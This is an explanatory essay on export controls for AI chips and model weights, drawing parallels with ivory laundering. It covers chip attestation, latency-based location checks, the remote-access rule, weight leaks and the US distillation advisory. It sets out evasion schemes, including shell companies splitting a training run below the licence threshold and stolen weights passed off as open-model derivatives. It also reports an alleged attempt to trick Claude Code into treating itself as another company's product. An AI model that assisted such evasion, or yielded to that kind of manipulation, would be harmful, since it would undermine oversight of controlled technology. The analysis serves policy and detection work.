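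Radiocarbon dating shows when an elephant died. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air, and the level has been falling since the mid-1960s. Elephants take in carbon-14 from the plants they eat. A tusk grows from its base, so the ivory there has the carbon-14 level of the elephant's last months, and a laboratory can match that level to a year.

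The same carbon-14 level can fit two different years, one when atmospheric levels were rising and one when they were falling. A second sample from nearer the tip, where the ivory is older, usually shows which is right. The second sample matters more now because atmospheric carbon-14 has dropped back to about its level before the nuclear tests, so ivory from an elephant killed this year can look like ivory from before 1950.

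Hsiang and Sekar cite a carbon-dating study that the geochemist Thure Cerling and his colleagues published in 2016. It covered 231 samples from the 14 seizures, which were made between 2002 and 2014. About 90% of the samples came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure, and only one came from an elephant that had been dead for more than six years. Shops often claimed that their ivory was old stock, but very little of the ivory in these shipments was old.

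### Why the tests stayed in the laboratory

Since 2013 CITES has told governments that seize 500 kilograms or more of ivory to take samples within 90 days and send them to a suitable laboratory. A year later the Secretariat wrote that some were not doing so. It had asked 14 countries about their ivory controls, including steps they had taken on sampling, and only five replied.

The rule still has little force. Zambia's seizure of March 2026 was large enough for the rule to apply, but Rice said in October that nobody had yet tested the ivory's DNA. Even a cooperative government has to pay for the tests and keep a chain of custody that a court will accept. The Secretariat suggested in 2014 that countries plan how to fund testing.

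These tests help investigators after a seizure, but an inspector in a Beijing ivory shop had only the card to check. A radiocarbon test typically costs several hundred dollars, about as much as a pair of licensed ivory chopsticks, and the laboratory has to cut or drill the ivory. Even then, the result might not have shown whether a carving was legal. The tusks China bought in 2008 included some from elephants that had died after the 1989 ban, so only a date of death after the sale would have proved a carving illegal.

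A better use of DNA would have been to profile every tusk before the 2008 sale. A laboratory could then have checked whether a suspect carving came from one of them.

### How a chip proves its identity

Servers, circuit boards and chips carry serial numbers, and the manufacturer can record which customer received each one. But a number printed on a label, like a mark on a tusk, can be copied or moved to another object. Prosecutors say US officers were shown replica servers with labels like these.

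Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also each contain their own secret key, a long number that the chip uses to prove which chip it is. This process is called attestation. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip combines it with the key to produce a signature, which it sends back. The computer checks the signature against a matching public key that the manufacturer has vouched for. The secret key never leaves the chip, and the random number changes each time, so an old reply cannot be reused.

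An empty server case would fail attestation, but attestation works only if the chip is switched on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore suggests that inspectors screen chips by serial number first, then use attestation to confirm the serial numbers.

Attestation identifies a chip but not its owner, and a chip may change hands several times before it reaches a user. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record what a buyer has received over the years, which may differ from what is on site today. Most buyers don't have to keep an inventory log for BIS.

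Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways of checking that a chip is where it should be. The ratings below are their own judgements.

| Check | What the checker does | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers | Low | Sellers can forge papers |
| On-site inspection | Visits and reads serial numbers | High | Expensive in staff time |
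| Video inspection | Directs staff with a camera, or watches fixed cameras | Medium | Staff can stage the scene |
| Random return | Has the owner send chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours | High | Needs a register and trained staff |
| Timed reply | Measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server | High | Works only once the chip is connected |

Data centres already remove and replace faulty chips, so random returns would add little disruption. In one study of 1,056 chips, the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. However, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think postal checks are not secure enough.

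### Measuring distance by the speed of a reply

Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is after its sale. The leading method combines attestation with timing. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known address, sends the chip a random number, then checks the signature on the chip's reply and records how long the reply took.

No signal can cover the distance faster than light. In optical fibre, light travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If t is the time between question and reply, the signal took at most half of t to travel each way, so the greatest possible distance is

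d = 200,000 km/s × t / 2

If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the signal took at most 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds) each way. At 200,000 kilometres per second, the chip is therefore within 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 kilometres of the landmark, measured along the fibre.

The table applies this to a landmark in Singapore. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,970 kilometres away.

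| Time to reply | Greatest distance | Could the chip be in mainland China? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | Only at the southern tip of Hainan |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | Yes, as far north as Shanghai |

The figure is an upper limit, and most chips are much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the chip take time to respond. A slow reply therefore isn't evidence that a chip has moved. A chip in Singapore on a busy network might take 40 milliseconds to reply, and the checker would have to ask again and use the fastest reply. A cautious checker might also use the speed of light in empty space, because some links don't use fibre, which would raise the limit for a 20-millisecond reply to 3,000 kilometres.

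Several landmarks give a better estimate, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach that uses past delays to estimate the chip's most likely region relative to each landmark, then combines those regions.

How many landmarks a country needs depends on how close it is to a forbidden destination. Singapore is far enough from China that a fairly slow reply from a chip there would still rule China out. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China by itself.

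### The bills and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved its own version in March 2026.

The House text of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the main provisions. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would choose the method, and periodic on-site audits would count, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to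 time chips' replies. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits and that an owner with notice can prepare for them, though Commerce could still make them random.

Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the Act and the two other export bills to the annual defence bill. According to the Swedish news digest *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), the House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. If Congress passes the defence bill this month with the one-year deadline unchanged, the requirement will start by the end of 2027.

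The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia told him they were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, quotes him recalling the reaction of the company's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

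Nvidia's work supports Foster's account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country a chip is in. The company has confirmed it is developing checks that estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. But installing the software is optional, and a customer who plans to send chips to China has no reason to do it.

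Few test results are available. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, which shows that the chips can take part in such a check but not how often a worldwide network would raise false alarms. They consider about a year realistic for building the system, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years. The paper also doubted that the H100's protection against reinstalling older, less secure firmware (the chip's built-in software) was strong enough.

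### What the method misses

A timed reply works only if the chip is switched on and connected, so it can't be used to track a server through a port or a warehouse. Some government and military data centres also have no internet connection, for security reasons. Supporters answer that a chip that never replies is itself a lead. If Company-1's servers had been covered by such a system, they should have begun replying from a data centre in Southeast Asia within weeks of delivery, and investigators would have had a reason to visit long before the December 2025 inspection. Offline data centres could be physically inspected instead, which the House bill allows.

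Removed and relabelled parts are less of a problem for timed replies than for paper records, because the key is inside the chip and stays the same when the chip is moved to another server or relabelled. The harder question is whether the key stays secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than those on existing chips. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a determined smuggler could deceive the method, but think it is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive.

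A location check also misses resales inside a country. If an approved company in Xi'an resold licensed H200s to a university across town, every chip would still be in China, as its licence requires, and would pass the check. Catching the resale would require a record of each chip's building and a landmark close by. Location checks are therefore more useful against the Malaysian route than against leaks from licensed buyers in China.

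*Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, raises a related objection. A chip in a Singapore server would have the same location whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. That is true, but it is a reason to check the customer as well as the location, since tracking would still detect a server that had been diverted to Shenzhen.

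### Cost, privacy and back doors

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and the cost of running the landmarks at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the highest annual figure is only about the price of 460 H200s at $27,000 each. The estimate comes from an earlier report by Grunewald's own institute, which has favoured this method since 2024, and it doesn't appear to include the cost of the staff who would follow up each alarm.

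CSET also found timed replies good value, as Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). His team compared inspections, video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and concluded that only physical inspections and timed replies were accurate and secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, so the result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it held across a wide range of them. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed replies and would reserve inspections for following up leads.

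Owners may not want a foreign government to know where their computers are. A reply after 20 milliseconds shows little more than which part of the world a chip is in, though a landmark in the same city can locate it much more precisely. The 2025 paper on hardware guarantees describes a more private design, in which the chip contacts the landmarks without identifying itself, works out its own position and confirms only that it is in a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says timed replies protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. Whether they do depends on the design, which the House bill leaves to Commerce.

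China has objected to tracking mainly on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had none. A year later, the Chinese embassy objected to the three export bills. According to Chow, its statement focused on damage to supply chains.

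A chip can answer a timed request without giving anyone the power to read a customer's data or switch the chip off. But an American company supplies the update that adds this function, under an American legal requirement, and a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that the update does nothing else. Outside experts could examine the firmware, but each government might distrust experts from the other country. Buyers in friendly countries may also have doubts, and CSIS asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

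The US government also has reason to care who runs the landmarks. Nvidia's system uses Nvidia's servers, so the company would be reporting on customers who bring it billions of dollars. It has already given US officials a count for Megaspeed that was 50,000 chips too low. The government or independent auditors could run the landmarks instead, but this would give another organisation access to the data.

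### A reply needs a register

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a central register of chips and their owners. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, has bought 1,000 chips, and 900 reply from Johor. An investigator with the register can ask about the other 100 by number. An investigator without it could assume that the data centre has only 900 chips.

The computer in Cambridge had a similar list of tusks, but once a tusk reached a buyer, nobody could find it again without visiting the buyer. A chip can identify itself years after the sale, if somebody sends the request and has a record of where the chip should be. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres pre-approved under one programme, but most other buyers have no such duty.

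## Renting computing power instead of moving chips

A register might correctly show 1,000 chips in Johor even if a laboratory in Beijing was using all of them. The laboratory can send its data to Johor over the internet and get a trained model back without possessing the chips.

The ivory trade has no close parallel to renting computing power, because a carver needs the tusk in the workshop. The nearest case is the Beijing company that avoided China's ration of raw ivory by importing pieces it had already carved in Hong Kong. Washington likewise restricted chips but mostly left alone the models trained on them. However, customs officers could still weigh the ivory in the Hong Kong carvings, while a model trained in Johor contains no part of the chips used to train it.

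### How a customer uses a distant chip

A cloud provider rents out computers in its data centres. To open an account, a customer gives a name and a means of payment, then chooses how many chips to rent. For small jobs, the provider's software sets up a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with other virtual machines. Customers who train large models usually rent whole servers, often hundreds of them on one fast network.

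The customer logs in over an encrypted connection, uploads code and training data, and starts the run. The program regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model so that a breakdown doesn't waste weeks of work. At the end, the customer downloads the weights, which takes a few hours over a fast connection, and stops paying.

### Why the shipping rules did not apply

US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and renting remote access to a chip doesn't move it. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a foreigner who used a program on an American server had not received an export, provided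 they couldn't download the program or obtain its code.

This left a large gap. Nobody could ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur without a licence, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. Some of these arrangements may still have carried legal risk. The November 2026 rule contains claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

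### The rule of November 2026

The new rule still controls chips, but renting out their computing power is what triggers it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip with "knowledge" that a data centre will use it to give certain companies "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes mainland China and Hong Kong. BIS reviews applications case by case.

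"Knowledge" is broader in US export law than in everyday speech. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. A data centre therefore can't protect itself by not asking who its customers are, and under the rule it should also check who owns or controls them.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across chips. That is about 750 H200s, or about 330 of the newer Blackwell B200s, which rate about 36,000 TPP each. Data centres networked to work as one count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over three linked buildings. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, which leaves it unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. A cautious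 provider would add up the chips used by all its Chinese customers.

A data centre that begins supplying Chinese companies after it receives its chips needs a licence too, even if its owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The usual exemption for foreign products with only a little American content doesn't apply.

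This requirement has one important exception, which lets companies rent any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users of shopping sites and social media. BIS says these don't pose the same security threat. According to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, American-owned companies in Malaysia and the four other countries added in November are exempt from the separate requirement for shipments there if they file monthly reports. They don't appear to be exempt from the rental requirement.

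The rule also seems to cover only exports. A sale between two companies inside the United States isn't one, so a data centre in Virginia could apparently rent the same chips to the same customers without a licence.

The threshold limits how many chips a customer uses at once, but not their total computing over time. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. On 750 H200s, which have about the same raw computing power as the chips it named, the same training would take a little over five months instead of eight weeks, and the data centre would need no licence under the remote-access rule. V3 is two years old, and today's leading models need far more computing, but a laboratory willing to wait could still do useful work below the threshold.

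These terms may change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. It will also have to interpret wording that other parts of the government wrote. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

### Reported effects on Chinese laboratories

According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. But under the rule, Moonshot could keep using overseas computing if it stayed below the threshold or its providers got licences, and the delay might then be much shorter.

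The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is gloomier about the whole industry, but it attributes the trouble both to tighter chip access and to American AI companies' crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the chip rule.

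The restrictions may also hurt data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand could be at risk, in an industry already facing questions about its financing and returns.

### Hiding the customer

A customer who wants to evade the rule has to hide who is using the chips, and the simplest way is to use a shell company. For example, a firm registered in Singapore with a local director could rent 700 chips and give the passwords to a laboratory in Beijing. A reseller can also hide the users without meaning to deceive anyone. If it rents 2,000 chips from a data centre and rents them on to dozens of smaller customers, the data centre knows only the reseller. The rule's words "or indirect" seem aimed at arrangements like these, but the data centre still has to find out about them.

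The exception for recommender systems offers cover closer to laundering. A Chinese shopping company could rent 5,000 chips to recommend products and use them half the time to train a language model. It would resemble the licensed Beijing shop that claimed to sell only mammoth ivory and kept elephant ivory under the table.

### One training run, six accounts

Suppose a laboratory needs 4,200 H200s for 90 days. That is 4,200 × 24 × 90, or about 9.1 million chip-hours, more than three times what DeepSeek reported for V3. The chips have a combined TPP of about 67 million, more than five times the threshold, so the laboratory sets up six shell companies, and each rents 700 chips from a different provider.

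| Who is looking | Chips they see | Chip-hours over 90 days | Combined TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 700 | 1.5 million | 11 million | No |
| Two providers comparing notes | 1,400 | 3.0 million | 22 million | Yes |
| An office with all six reports | 4,200 | 9.1 million | 67 million | Yes |

At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, each provider would earn about $4.5 million from what looks like a medium-sized customer.

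Splitting one training run this way is harder than splitting the payments, because the chips in a run normally exchange results many times a minute and the connection between two cities is far slower than the network inside a building. Researchers have developed methods that let groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally, but these lose some efficiency. If the loss were a fifth, the laboratory would need about 5,250 chips and one or two more shell companies. Other work can be split with almost no loss, including small experiments, testing, and generating practice data for a model. A laboratory could use its rented chips for that work and keep the chips it owns for the main run.

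Pooled reporting would help most when the laboratory is careless. If each provider told one government office who each customer was, who owned and paid for it, and how many chips it used each day, the office might notice six young companies that started and stopped renting in the same weeks and paid from the same bank. This would do for customers roughly what the computer in Cambridge did for tusk numbers. If the laboratory used different banks and staggered the dates, the six would look like any other customers renting several hundred chips, and the office would have to investigate many innocent companies to find them.

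Under the November rule, each data centre is to check its own customers, but BIS's summary of the rule doesn't mention pooling the results. BIS came closer to pooling in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. Providers would have reason to object, since a list of who is renting how much is valuable to competitors, and host countries may not want the US government to have it.

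### What a provider can know

A provider first checks who the customer is. It can ask for company registration papers and the names of the real owners, but a nominee can hold shares on someone else's behalf, and the provider has few means of finding out. Chinese buyers of licensed H200s, who must screen their own customers, face the same difficulty.

A two-person company founded last spring is unlikely to have $4.5 million of its own, and the provider can see from billing records which account the payment comes from. A careful customer can route the money through another firm first, but each extra step adds cost and another person who knows about the arrangement.

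Patterns of use are harder to disguise. Training a large model keeps hundreds of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A recommender system serving shoppers is usually busiest when people are awake, though the company also has to train it occasionally. A provider can see electricity use and network traffic even when it can't read the customer's data. Customers encrypt what they send, and Nvidia's recent chips can also encrypt work in progress.

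A regulator could also compare a provider's invoices with its electricity use. A data centre with 1,000 chips can supply 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its invoices account for 500,000 and its electricity bill shows the chips running almost constantly, somebody used nearly all of the other 220,000. It may have been the provider's own engineers, but an inspector would know to ask about the gap. Electricity records would be harder to fake than a count of tusks, especially if the inspector got them from the power company.

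The weakness is the provider's motive, since a Malaysian data centre that borrowed heavily to build for Chinese customers has little to gain from discovering that its best customer is a front company. The knowledge test is meant to give the data centre a reason to check, but an inspector first has to notice that it failed to do so.

### Cutting the customer off

There is a good argument that the US government should prefer rented chips to exported ones. A server smuggled to Shenzhen works for its owner until it breaks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can only try to stop the next one. A cloud provider can close a customer's account in minutes. It also keeps payment and log-in records that investigators can request, and it needs American permission or goodwill to get its next generation of chips.

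Renting may also reduce smuggling, since a laboratory that can rent Blackwells in Johor has less reason to buy smuggled ones. If the new rule ends most renting, some of that demand will probably move to smuggled chips, over which BIS has less control.

But cutting off a customer only helps before the customer has what it came for. In the example, suppose one of the six providers discovers the truth on day 60 and closes the laboratory's account. The laboratory still has its saved copies of the model. It has lost 700 chips for 30 days, about 504,000 chip-hours, or less than 6% of the run, and could make that up elsewhere. The provider also has to be honest, because a dishonest one can send the chips themselves to China, as prosecutors allege happened with servers bought for Megaspeed.

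Rented chips add to China's computing power just as owned ones do. Supervised renting helps the United States only if officials are willing to limit what customers do with the chips or to end the rentals in a crisis. The November rule allows this, because BIS can grant licences with conditions. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the rule will amount to a ban above the threshold.

A jump in unofficial server prices in mainland China after the February deadline would probably be an early sign that renters are turning to smugglers, though a chip shortage or a crackdown on smuggling would also push prices up. The number of licences would be better evidence, but BIS doesn't normally publish it.

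## Model weights: copies, derived models and distillation

When a laboratory stops renting chips, it keeps only the file of weights it rented them to produce. Permits work much less well on that file than on a tusk or a server.

The size of a model's weight file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. DeepSeek's V3, which anyone may download, has 671 billion weights, mostly at 8 bits each, and fills roughly 700 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights fills 1 terabyte at 8 bits and 2 terabytes at 16. A portable disk for backing up a laptop holds 2 terabytes or more. American companies don't publish the size of their best models, but even a model with five trillion weights would fit on a few such disks.

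A permit for two kilograms of ivory carvings limits the trader to that amount, but a licence to send one copy of a model doesn't limit the recipient, who can make identical copies at almost no cost. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner can't detect a theft by counting stock. The file can cross a border over an ordinary internet connection without passing a customs officer, and police who recover a stolen disk can't tell whether the thief kept another copy.

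A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has just enough to hold a trillion weights at 8 bits each. Chip controls therefore limit how many customers the thief can serve, though running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

### American law on weights

BIS announced its first controls on model weights on 13 January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) describes them as covering certain closed models. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, roughly thirty times the number used to train V3. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could mostly move such weights without a licence. The rule did not control open weights, or closed weights less capable than the best open ones.

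The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and a year for some of its data-centre requirements. On 13 May BIS began to withdraw the rule and promised a replacement, without setting a date or describing its contents, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS formally withdrew the rule in its remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, in which BIS states that it never enforced the earlier one. The new rule's summary covers chips, data centres and chip factories, and contains no control on weights.

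In December 2026, no American rule seems to require a licence to export closed weights as a class. Exporters still need a licence to send almost any American technology to most companies on the Entity List, or to anyone for certain military uses. Published weights fall outside the export regulations.

The government can still act against a single model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The order also covered the company's own foreign employees (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls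 on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Commerce lifted it on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

That order treated the use of a model on an American server as an export. BIS had earlier held that a foreigner who runs a program remotely, and can't download it, has received nothing. Sending the weights themselves abroad would clearly have been an export. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the motives behind the January rule would outlast the Biden administration. The June order suggests that they did, although the rule itself did not survive.

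Suppose an American company wants to run its best closed model in a Malaysian data centre. It can get the chips without a licence if the seller files reports. Since 2016, US rules have not counted sending a file with strong end-to-end encryption as an export, provided nobody deliberately stores it in a country such as China or Russia. The company has to decrypt the weights in Malaysia to run the model, and giving a foreign employee the key could count as an export. That export would usually need no licence, because Malaysia is not under embargo. BIS could write security conditions for weights into a chip licence, but this company doesn't need one. The H200 licences for China are stricter, since they limit who may receive weights trained on the chips.

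### When an authorised copy leaks

The best-documented leaks began with a copy that somebody held lawfully. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the files were already on too many computers for that to stop their spread.

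In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu", and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, and said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies it.

The LLaMA and "miqu" cases are both diversion, since a lawful recipient passed the weights on to people who weren't entitled to them. Neither is laundering, because the LLaMA files circulated under their own name, and the name "miqu" hid where the model came from without making it look lawful.

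Frontier weights are a more attractive target, and the public evidence about their security is thin and mostly old. In May 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It thought protecting weights against the most capable governments would take years and require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, the new measures were aimed at criminal groups and similar attackers, not the most sophisticated insiders. No frontier developer appears to have announced the theft of its best model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer might not notice a theft or might not announce it.

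One of Anthropic's security measures limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, so that such a large file would take longer to steal.

| Speed at which data can leave | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 3 months |

A model can still serve customers under a low limit, because text takes up little data. A data centre that produces 100,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one) sends out about 3 megabits a second. A thief who hid the weights in a flow of that size would need about a month to get them out, which gives the owner time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee who can bring in a disk, and somebody has to enforce it in every building that holds a copy, including the one in Malaysia.

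### Claiming an open model as the ancestor

Developers often fine-tune open-weight models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Thousands of these derived models are available, and their makers usually name the parent model. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could fine-tune them slightly and sell access to the result, falsely claiming it was derived from Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

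This is laundering, and most of the conditions that helped wildlife traders are present. The legal trade is large, and customers who see only a model's answers can't inspect the model. Nobody certifies which model another was derived from, so the thief doesn't need to forge a certificate.

Someone who passes off a stolen model as a derivative of an open one faces two difficulties that an ivory carver did not. First, if he publishes the weights, their layout must match that of the parent he names, including the number of layers and the size of each, so most stolen models could not pass as derivatives of most open ones. He can avoid this by keeping the weights on his own server. Second, he needs a reason to disguise the model. A Chinese laboratory that uses a stolen model in private has none, but one with customers in Europe or America could face lawsuits there.

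No public case of this kind involves a stolen frontier model, but a smaller false claim came to light in 2024. A student team in California released a model that could read images and described it as their own work, built on Meta's Llama 3. Users found it almost identical to a Chinese open-weight model built on the same base. The Chinese developers had trained theirs on unpublished scans of ancient writing on bamboo slips, and the students' model could read those characters too, with the same mistakes. The team apologised and withdrew it. Both models were open, so the students broke no export law.

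### Distillation and the advisory of September 2026

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The developer doesn't need a copy of the teacher's weights. The student's weights come from its own training and contain none of the teacher's.

Distilling a model can take only a few thousand answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A former Alibaba engineer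 told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that the companies have taken billions of tokens from these models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

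OpenAI restricts the use of its output to build competing models, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. The companies allegedly got round these terms and the American firms' regional restrictions by hiding who was sending the requests. They used cloud providers and resellers that strip out user details, as well as grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a provider blocked one path, the companies' software switched to another. MiniMax is also accused of trying to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

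China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Neither reply addresses the proxies and shared accounts, the alleged conduct in the advisory that is hardest to defend. In private talks in Chengdu that July, Chinese officials had told the Americans they were open to acting on theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

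Distillation differs from ivory laundering because there is no illegal item to disguise. It is generally legal, and Chinese researchers have described it openly in published papers. The proxies hide the customer, as a shell company does when it rents chips. Something closer to laundering would be possible if Washington made it illegal to train on American models' answers. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released openly under a licence that permits such use. A laboratory could keep a store of that model's answers and claim that answers from a closed model also came from it, since stored text has no serial number.

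### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of one per cent of that, and at an assumed $15 per million tokens would cost only $150,000. A small amount can still have a large effect if it teaches the right skill, as the 5,000 answers in Shanghai were meant to do, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of the effect.

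The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are also odd. According to the advisory, the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, its reasoning model. But two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the first V3 in December 2024 and the first R1 a month later. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. They also call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. When DeepSeek published that figure, only some of the GPT-4 models on the list existed.

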